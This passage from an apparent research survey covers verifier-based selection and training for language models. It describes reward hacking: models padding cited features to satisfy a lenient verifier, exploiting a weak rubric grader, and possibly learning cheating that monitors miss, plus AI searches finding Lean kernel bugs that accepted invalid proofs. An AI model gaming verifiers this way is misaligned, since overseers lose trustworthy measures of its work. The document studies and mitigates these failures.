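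When best-of-N uses a single generator, a uniform shift in scores doesn't matter because the ranking stays the same. It can matter when a system mixes candidates from two generators, because the stronger model's wrong answers may then outrank the weaker model's correct ones.

### Remedies at selection time

The simplest remedy is to stop at the right N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under fairly general conditions the average true score has at most one turning point as N grows. If that point is a peak, it is easy to find numerically from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

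Another option is to keep N large but rely less on the scores. In "soft" best-of-N, the system draws its answer at random from the N candidates, with each candidate's probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its proxy score. With two candidates whose scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1 and 99% of the time if $\lambda$ is 5. If $\lambda$ is zero, the system ignores the scores.

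Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy match the true score except among the top 5% of responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With the best $\lambda$, soft selection scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates onward. In a more realistic test with trained proxies, soft selection kept the true score at its peak as N grew. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best $\lambda$ was zero.

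They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution. It comes close to the ideal trade-off between a high proxy score and a small divergence, and it has only one parameter to set, but it still over-optimizes if that parameter is too high. All these methods must be tuned on a sample of true scores, from people or from a better but slower judge, and the tuning may not suit a new kind of prompt.

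Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliar answers instead. They trained a small network on ordinary answers from the generator to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the answer's score. Training the network requires no labels, and the penalty adds about as much computation as scoring the answer.

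The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, first at the best N and then at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
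| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered nearly ten points at N = 512 and raised the peak. But on the two harder sets, the system did best without the reward model. The penalty couldn't make a bad verifier useful there, though it reduced the losses from using one.

It is also unclear how much the penalty has to do with sound reasoning. In the paper's example, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong solution that didn't put its final answer in the required format, while the penalized score favoured a short, correct solution in the usual format. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding badly formatted answers. Penalizing unusual answers could also remove the rare correct ones that are the main reason to draw hundreds of candidates for a hard problem.

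Ichihara and colleagues compared several penalties for moving away from the generator's normal output, and one based only on response length did as well as or better than the more elaborate ones. This would make sense if much of the over-optimization comes from the reward models' bias toward long answers.

An ensemble averages the scores of several verifiers, so a mistake by one has less influence. This helps only to the extent that the verifiers make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which ensembles of reward models with separately pretrained base models resisted over-optimization better than ensembles whose models shared a base model and differed only in later training. Even in the more varied ensembles, the models had some failures in common, which averaging can't remove.

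In Iyengar's data on language-model judges, taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of one raised the success rate on the GPQA science questions by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, where many wrong answers get most of the judges' votes, it changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

### Training against a flawed verifier

Selecting one of N candidates can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the original generator. A trick the generator would use once in a billion attempts therefore stays rare, even with thousands of candidates. Training has no such limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced and can reinforce whatever the verifier rewarded.

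Gao and colleagues also trained generators against their proxies by reinforcement learning, and the gold score again rose and then fell. The trained generators moved much further from the original model before the gold score peaked, and the peak was somewhat higher, but the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores at the same proxy score. Penalizing drift from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given amount of drift, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

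Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) document a more recent case in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At Scale AI, they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model judged which criteria the answer met. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, which was not used in training, checked the results.

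With the weak grader, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The share would grow somewhat anyway once real improvements ran out, because the grader's random errors would then make up more of the new credit. But the answers also got worse on an independent benchmark, HealthBench, where the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

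The weak grader's recurring mistakes were giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, crediting claims that an answer implied but never stated, and accepting answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model exploited the weak grader at about the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter version.

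A better grader did not fix gaps in the rubric. The panel's judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The panel is a stronger judge, but it could still be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task with computable answers. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action depending on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a model has to say which features decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can compute the correct answer for each.

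The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never makes an answer fail that check, and the model learned to pad its answers. In one case it cited eight features when three were enough. Its verifier score reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score for the same number of steps raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

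Another flawed verifier, which checked only the decision and not the reasons, soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Before training, the researchers had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements and a short trial run predicted which kind of failure would follow. The padding verifier did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and clear damage in seven. The researchers couldn't explain why the amount of damage varied, and the task is very narrow.

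Checks during training can help detect and correct over-optimization. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They compared how likely the model was to write a given answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward showed no sign of the peak. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a correction based on audits of the verifier reversed a decline in a language model's correctness.

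Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects is riskier, since the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also removed some cheating that the monitors hadn't detected, but they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors. They note that developers still report cheating by recent frontier models in their own documents. It seems to be getting rarer, though. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

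## Fixed-budget experiments: more candidates or more checks

Most of the results so far compare methods at the same number of candidates, which ignores the compute used for checking. That compute is negligible for a small reward model but not for a generative verifier. A compute-matched comparison gives every method the same total compute for generating and checking candidates.

### What a check costs

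A language model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token it writes. Singhi and colleagues used models of the same size to solve and to check, so only the number of tokens affects the comparison. Suppose the system writes $S$ solutions and checks each one $V$ times, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution. The total cost, measured in solutions, is

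$$C = S(1+\lambda V).$$

The token limit for their trained verifiers was twice the limit for solutions, so $\lambda$ was 2. A budget of 72 then buys any of these:

- 72 solutions with no checks, which the system can put to a majority vote
- 24 solutions checked once each, at a cost of 3 per solution
- 8 solutions checked four times each, at a cost of 9 per solution

The value of 2 comes from length limits, and real checks can be much shorter. In Zhou and colleagues' small comparison, GPT-4o's checks were short enough that $\lambda$ was about 0.4. The same budget would then cover 51 solutions checked once each. The case against checking is therefore weaker when the verifier is brief and still accurate.

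### Majority voting against a generative verifier

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A copy of the model, trained to check solutions, then wrote up to 32 checks of each. The system averaged the verdicts on each solution and submitted the solution with the highest average. The experiment compared this method with a majority vote that used no checks.

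With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions but used about 16 times as much compute, because a solution with 32 checks takes 65 units of compute and a solution alone takes one. When Singhi and colleagues compared different numbers of solutions and checks at equal compute, majority voting did better at low budgets. The verifier needed 8 times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The largest run, 256 solutions with 32 checks each, used about that much compute, so a larger run might have gained more.

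The main problem was that single checks were unreliable. In most cases the system needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, and a budget of 72 allows that many checks for only one solution. Voting needs no checks, but here it stopped improving at around 128 solutions. A verifier can pick out correct answers that are too rare to win a vote, which probably explains why hard problems gained most from checking. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, the verifier's success rate was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms.

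The pattern held for other models and tests, but the amounts varied widely. AIME is an American school competition whose problems are harder than most of those in MATH.

| Model and test | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Compute for the gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | trained | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | trained | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | trained on MATH | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
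| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted only | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | prompted only | not given | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted only | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

These tests are small. A gain of 1.7% on 128 MATH problems is about two problems, and a gain of 2.5% on the 30 problems in a year's AIME is less than one. The evidence that voting does better at low budgets is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much a verifier eventually adds.

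Most of the models here, and in the other fixed-budget experiments below, are small or old by the standards of late 2026. QwQ-32B is the closest to current practice because it is a reasoning model. It needed the least extra compute to gain from checking, which could mean that better models need less. But Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. The factors of 8 and 128 may not apply to a frontier model and would need to be measured again.

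Voting is of little use for programs and essays, so the low-compute alternative to checking is to submit a candidate chosen at random. A verifier can improve on random choice far more easily than on voting.

### How the best split grows with the budget

Once the budget is large enough for checking to pay, the system still has to divide it. Singhi and colleagues ran up to 128 solutions with up to 128 checks each, found the number of solutions and the number of checks that worked best at each budget, and fitted a power law to each. On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, the best numbers grew as

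$$S \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V \propto C^{0.39}.$$

With ten times the budget, the system should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. The exponents add up to nearly 1, as expected, because the cost is roughly proportional to $S \times V$ when each solution gets many checks.

The exponents for solutions and checks were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. The number of solutions grew faster than the number of checks in all three cases. But a budget 100 times larger means 14 times as many solutions under the earlier pair of exponents and 32 times as many under the Qwen2.5-7B pair, so the fitted rule is a poor guide to exact numbers for a new model.

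### Paying for a better verifier

Compute can also go into training the verifier. Singhi and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter verifier they had trained with the same model given only two worked examples in its prompt. The trained verifier reached the same accuracy with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute, even though its checks could be twice as long. Its best accuracy was also higher.

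To make the training data, the model wrote four solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, was given the reference solutions and wrote four checks of each of the model's solutions, or 120,000 checks in total. The researchers discarded checks that reached the wrong verdict and balanced the numbers of positive and negative verdicts. The compute formula includes none of this one-off work, which is negligible for a developer who runs the verifier on millions of problems but not for someone with a few hundred. Training also requires problems with known answers, though a verifier trained on MATH did generalize to the harder AIME problems.

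Without a good verifier, training the generator may be a better use of the budget. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tried this on hard programming problems with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. For each target problem, one copy of the model invents practice problems with tests and reference programs, and another copy trains on them. The first copy earns the most reward for problems that the second solves about half the time. Training never uses the target problem's tests. With no verifier, the average success rate of eight attempts rose by 35 percentage points.

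The method's advantage over other methods shrank as the verifier got stronger, and it failed on problems that the model almost never solved to begin with. Yoshiyama and colleagues measured the result after training converged rather than at a fixed budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much checking or sampling the same compute would have allowed.

### Cheap scores against written checks

A reward model uses much less compute than a verifier that writes out its checks. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to score mathematics solutions. Scoring 32 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, took 2% as much compute as generating them. Checking the 32 solutions once with Heimdall, a generative verifier the same size as the generator, took about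 1.5 times as much compute as generating them.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. LiveBench Math is a collection of mathematics problems.

| Method, with 32 candidates | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (one attempt) | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N with the reward model | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
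| Vote weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Used alone, the reward model did worse than voting on all three mathematics tests, and with more candidates it fell further behind. Combining its scores with the vote beat both. The last method in the table groups the solutions by final answer and gives each answer the score

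$$\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward-model score of the $n_a$ solutions that reached answer $a$, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. With 32 candidates, an answer that appears once and scores 0.95 loses 0.87 and ends at 0.08. An answer that appears 12 times with an average of 0.5 loses only 0.13 and ends at 0.37, so it wins. A single overrated solution can no longer decide the result.

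At equal compute, the combined methods outperformed Heimdall up to about $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations per problem, roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions. Above that budget, Heimdall did better if it checked each solution twice. With only one check per solution, it did not catch up even at 128 candidates, the most that Montgomery and colleagues tried.

The gap was wider when measured in time on a single graphics processor, because writing tokens one after another is slow. The generator took 24 minutes to write 32 solutions. The reward model scored them in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 57 minutes to check them twice.

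The paper's largest reported advantage for the reward model, 15.3 percentage points on AIME 2025, came at a time limit of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, that is just long enough for the generative system to write and check one or two solutions, while the system with the reward model writes about 16. The gap therefore reflects the time long checks take more than the quality of the verdicts. A smaller generative verifier might also have done better at these time limits, since Heimdall has about 20 times as many parameters as the reward model.

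### Choosing the split from a pilot

These results suggest rules of thumb, such as voting when compute is scarce and increasing solutions faster than checks. Iyengar argues that every such rule fails somewhere, and that a builder should choose the split from a small trial on similar problems. The method, called SPLIT, works as follows:

1. Collect a pilot, typically 32 attempts at each of a set of problems, and label every attempt as correct or wrong. Record the verifier's verdict on each.
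2. Estimate how the generator's success rate and the verifier's error rates vary from problem to problem, and how far repeated judgements of the same answer agree.
3. Use the success formula to predict the result of every affordable combination of generator, number of candidates, and number of checks or acceptance threshold.
4. Run the combination with the highest prediction.

To test this, Iyengar ran the planner on half of each benchmark's problems and measured success on the other half. In every setting, the planner's choice came within about 0.8 percentage points, on average, of the best combination in hindsight. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short when language models acted as judges and each judgement used as much of the budget as a new candidate.

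| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Growth rule from Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| One judgement per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judgements per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Using nine judgements per candidate gave the worst results even on GPQA, where extra judgements do improve selection. A candidate with nine judgements uses 10 units, so the smallest budget, 16 units, allows only one candidate, compared with eight at one judgement each.

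Some of the fixed rules fail for less interesting reasons. On MATH, with a simulated verifier, always using the strongest model lost 12 points. Most of that loss came from budgets too small for even one attempt by Llama-3-70B, where the rule submitted nothing. The planner made the obvious choice of three attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model instead and reached 36%. The growth rule lost nearly as much for the same reason, and Iyengar notes that Singhi and colleagues never proposed it for choosing between generators.

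The 0.8-point figure is for whichever version of the planner did best in each setting. On software fixes, a simpler version that ignored the link between an issue's difficulty and the verifier's leniency lost 2.4 points, hardly better than a fixed threshold. Choosing between the two versions automatically lost 0.6 points.

The planner can choose well even when its predictions are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its worst prediction at each budget was off by 11 points on average, but its choices were only half a point below the best. If the test problems are harder than the pilot problems, every prediction is too high by a similar amount, so the ranking hardly changes.

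A pilot also helps a builder decide whether to use a second generator. Dividing the attempts between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a small Google model, would add 5 points on MATH if the two models failed independently. They mostly fail on the same problems, so the actual gain was 1.6 points, compared with the 2.4 that SPLIT predicted.

None of these budgets include labelling. Grading 32 attempts at each of half of the 128 MATH problems takes about 2,000 labels per generator. An answer key makes this automatic, but without an automatic grader, people would have to read all 2,000 attempts. The pilot must also use the same generator as the final system. When Iyengar tried to forecast the results of newer software agents from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method greatly underestimated their success.

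### When more judges lower precision

A majority vote among nine judges can be less accurate than a single judge. The vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges give, and for some wrong answers that verdict is "correct."

With many candidates, success depends on the ratio of the verifier's false-positive rate $f$ to its true-positive rate $t$. Let $f_k$ and $t_k$ be the rates for a majority vote of $k$ judgements. As Iyengar proves, $k$ judgements give lower precision than one judgement exactly when

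$$\frac{f_k}{f_1} > \frac{t_k}{t_1},$$

that is, when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Suppose 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and each judge accepts these 75% of the time but accepts the other wrong answers only 5% of the time. One judge then accepts 47% of all wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts all the convincing ones and none of the others. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, so does the panel. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, replacing the single judge with the panel lowers precision from 56% to 50%.

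If each judge instead accepts any correct answer 60% of the time, and nothing else changes, a large panel accepts all the correct answers. Precision then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers than a single judge. The false-positive rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether extra judges help.

On MATH-500, using nine judgements instead of one multiplied the share of wrong answers accepted by 1.05, to 53.4%, and the share of correct answers accepted by only 1.03, to 95.5%. These totals combine problems of very different difficulty, so Iyengar also checked each problem separately. Nine judgements lowered the limit on precision for 61% of the problems, but the average limit stayed at about 72%. The measured success rate hardly changed, which means the extra judgements wasted compute but did no real harm.

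On GPQA, by contrast, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter and acceptance of correct ones rose by 7%. The limit on precision rose for 86% of the problems, which explains the 4.8-point gain in success rate with 64 candidates. Judges evidently disagreed more about wrong answers to science questions, so a vote could cancel some of their mistakes.

Predictions based on the judges' average error rates would have had the right direction for both benchmarks, but for GPQA the predicted gain was 10 points and the actual gain was 4.8. Averaging removes the variation in the judges' error rates with question difficulty. When Iyengar instead used the judges' acceptance rates for each pilot answer, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

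### Filtering a single patch

A verifier can also lower the success rate when there is only one candidate. Iyengar used released results from a 32-billion-parameter agent that writes patches for the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Submitting one patch for every issue resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only the patches with an estimated probability of at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%.

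With one candidate, a filter can't raise the success rate, because it can't correct a wrong patch and every correct patch it rejects is a lost success. The two figures imply that the verifier accepted about 77% of the correct patches. With more candidates, another correct patch may be available to replace a rejected one, so stricter filters become worthwhile. The planner used no filter with one patch, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

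This scoring counts submitting no patch as just as bad as submitting a wrong one. A maintainer who has to review everything the agent submits might well prefer the filter, since it also removes wrong patches. For someone who wants a patch every time, the simplest fix is to submit the highest-scoring one. This avoids the filter's loss when the agent generates only one patch, and with two or more it beat every threshold Iyengar tried.

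### Ranking cheaply before an expensive check

Using the same split between generating and checking for every problem wastes compute on easy problems and stops the search too soon on hard ones. One way to adapt is to score all the candidates with a check that uses little compute, then run a more compute-intensive check only on the promising ones.

Suppose generating and scoring a candidate uses 1 unit of the budget and a full check uses 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score. Half of the high scorers would pass the check, as would 1% of the other candidates. A system that checks every candidate uses 11 units on each and needs about 17 candidates on average to find one that passes, for a total of about 186 units. A system that checks only the high scorers generates 20 candidates on average and checks two of them, for a total of 40 units.

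That 40 also tells the system when a check is worth buying. Throwing a candidate away and carrying on costs another 40 units on average, so a 10-unit check makes sense only if the candidate has more than a 25% chance of passing. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, prove that the best policy always has this form. If $c_g$ is the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, $c_v$ the cost of a check, and $h$ a candidate's chance of passing given its score, the break-even chance $\tau$ solves

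$$c_v\,\mathbb{E}[\max(h-\tau,0)] = \tau\,c_g,$$

and the lowest possible average cost is $c_v/\tau$. In the example, $\tau$ is 0.25 and the cost is 40.

A real system doesn't know $h$ for a new problem. The paper's algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds with a steadily growing budget. In each round it generates more candidates, ranks all the unchecked ones by score, and checks the top few. It stops as soon as one passes. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's average search effort is at most 154 times the minimum. This bound is too loose for planning, but it guarantees that problems with a low minimum effort still take relatively little effort with ADAP. In the experiments, ADAP used three to four times as much effort as the lowest-effort successful search chosen in hindsight.

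Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP with two small Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics and on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. ADAP succeeded in every trial, while the best fixed split with the same average budget succeeded in 74.4% of trials on mathematics and 88% on programming. On programming, ADAP averaged 140 candidates and 61 checks, while the fixed split used 426 candidates and 32 checks on every problem, regardless of difficulty.

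ADAP reached 100% partly because it keeps going until a candidate passes, and the researchers kept only problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, which left 27 of the 60 mathematics problems. On an unsolvable problem, ADAP would run until someone stopped it. The resource-intensive check was also perfect, because it compared answers with the published ones or ran the hidden tests that define success. If the check sometimes accepted wrong answers, a search that stops only when a candidate passes would return a wrong answer on many hard problems.

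### Checking at chosen steps

A system can also check unfinished solutions. In beam search, it keeps several partial solutions, extends each by one step in a few different ways, and keeps the ones that score highest under a process reward model, which can score partial work. At the other extreme, best-of-N checks each solution once, at the end. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps between checks.

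A monkey typing at random illustrates the trade-off. On a keyboard of 26 letters, with a perfect check after every letter, the monkey needs about 78 tries to type a given three-letter word. If the check comes only after every three letters, it needs about 17,600 tries. Frequent checks therefore save a bad generator a lot of work, but a good one would rarely need them.

The experiments on MATH-500 roughly fit this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the weakest generator, did best when checked after every step. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger one, did best when checked every three steps. It then reached about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the compute it needed to reach 87.5% when checked after every step. Much of the checking after every step was redundant, since more than half of the verifier's scores changed by less than 1% of their range over two steps.

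Harder problems within MATH needed more frequent checks. But on the AIME problems, which are harder still, less frequent checks tended to work better at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have been less reliable on those problems, or that they benefit from a wider search.

They then chose the interval separately for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 other problems. With 64 solutions per problem, this reached 90.1%, against 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-N, with about half the compute. Most of the reduction came from generating less rather than checking less, because their method extends only the partial solutions that survive each check. Choosing the interval this way relies on the difficulty labels in MATH, which a new problem doesn't have.

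With a large budget, a bigger verifier used half as often beat a small one used at every step. It was less clear how to divide parameters between generator and verifier. Under beam search, a large generator with a small verifier did better, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, but a small generator with a large verifier generally reached higher peak performance under a variant that explores more varied solutions.

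The interval in that work is fixed in advance. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) instead varies the number of checks within a solution. At each step, simple rules remove proposals that are malformed or contradict what the solution has already established. A small network scores the remaining proposals, and the spread of the scores determines how many of the top-ranked proposals go to the compute-intensive verifier. With Llama 3.2 1B on MATH, the full method solved 55.2% of the problems with an average of 44.8 verifier calls, while beam search solved 51.8% with 64 calls.

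Adding one part at a time shows where the gain came from:

| Method | Verifier calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposal | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Add the simple rules | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Add ranking, with a fixed number of checks | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full method, with a varying number of checks | 44.8 | 55.2% |

It is unclear why the last step, varying the number of checks, works. Qu argues that a choice between proposals with similar scores should get more checks, but the formula in the paper assigns more checks when the scores are further apart. The full method may also use a better-trained ranking than the version above it in the table, so varying the number of checks may not explain the whole improvement. The count also excludes the compute used to generate proposals and train the network.

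### Stopping at the first acceptance

The easiest adaptive rule to add to an existing system is to stop when a candidate passes, which does not reduce accuracy if the verifier only accepts or rejects. In simulations based on CodeContests programs and their public tests, Iyengar found that stopping at the first acceptance succeeded about as often as using the whole budget and saved 5% to 25% of it, with the largest saving at the largest budget.

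The saved compute can go to problems that have no accepted program yet. When the planner did this and chose the most promising problem and generator for each new attempt, success rose by 0.56 points on average. The gain was small because most of the problems were not solved by any generator, and success was only about 16% even at the largest budget.

Stopping early is harder when the system generates all its candidates in parallel, because they may all finish at about the same time. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, address this by getting answers from unfinished solutions. Whenever a reasoning model writes "Wait", as it often does when reconsidering something, the system copies the unfinished solution, prompts the copy for a final answer, and scores that answer. If any score passes a threshold, every candidate stops.

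The verifier has to be very fast because it runs every time an answer appears. Kim and colleagues use a single network layer that processes the generator's internal representations of all the answers together, so agreement between candidates can raise a score. This layer scores 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a generative verifier that reads them and picks one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, the system matched the best accuracy of other fast verifiers in less than half the time. The score threshold for stopping the search needs tuning on problems with known answers, and a threshold that is too low would end the search on a wrong answer before a correct one appeared.

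## Systems in use: machine-checked mathematics and AI-written code

Researchers running a controlled experiment know which candidates are correct, but people who use AI for real work usually don't, so they depend on whatever checks are available. Mathematicians have a checker that makes almost no mistakes, while programmers rarely have anything as reliable. The mathematicians' experience in 2026 shows what remains to be done once verifier errors are no longer the main problem.

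### What a Lean check establishes

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces this definition to the mathematician David Hilbert. Lean's logic is more elaborate but works on the same principle. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but Lean keeps track of these gaps and of every axiom the proof uses.

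The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't certify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a Lean version stated for all natural numbers would look right but be false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

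That slip would do little harm, because a false statement has no proof and the kernel would reject every attempt at one. The dangerous mistakes leave a statement true but easier to prove than intended. A version that covered only exponents divisible by four would be true, and Lean would accept a translation of Fermat's seventeenth-century proof for $n=4$. So if a model writes both the statement and the proof, the kernel tends to filter out statements that are too strong but not those that are too weak.

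Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and the amount of reading varies enormously. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, a 2026 paper on a theorem about Fourier series, describes a project that put everything a reader must check into one file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole project. At the other extreme, the company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Around 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter there, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

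According to Xena, the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. However, the system could still have proved the theorem if a definition was too broad.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that AI tools exposed several bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, and that Lean accepted some invalid proofs. These included a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for whole numbers. An independent checker, Nanoda, also missed the errors. Stroebl and colleagues' description of proof checkers as having no false positives is very nearly right for proofs written in good faith. It is less safe to rely on when a generator is searching for anything that passes,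 because the search can succeed by finding even a very rare fault.

Running the check can also take powerful hardware. Anthropic's formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. The Xena post reports that attempts to compile it ran out of memory until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Ten results and 218 definitions

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an unreleased model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the metadata list no "sorry" gaps (placeholders for missing proofs) in any of the ten main results.

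Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of this release a person would have to read. The proofs total 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so a person can leave more than 99.7% of the material to the kernel. The statement of one disputed result is 223 lines long, which they describe as an afternoon's reading for the right person.

The twelve statement files are difficult to check because they introduce 218 new definitions in support of 38 theorem statements. Every file imports Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics that human experts have vetted, but defines the central notions afresh. A reader has to compare each new definition with the standard meaning. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. Two of the other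 statements need only three each.

Kallel and El Louadi concede that bytes are a crude measure of reading effort, since an easy definition counts the same as a hard one. Their practical advice, to write statements with library definitions wherever they exist, doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Such a statement may be longer, but a mathematician can check it sooner.

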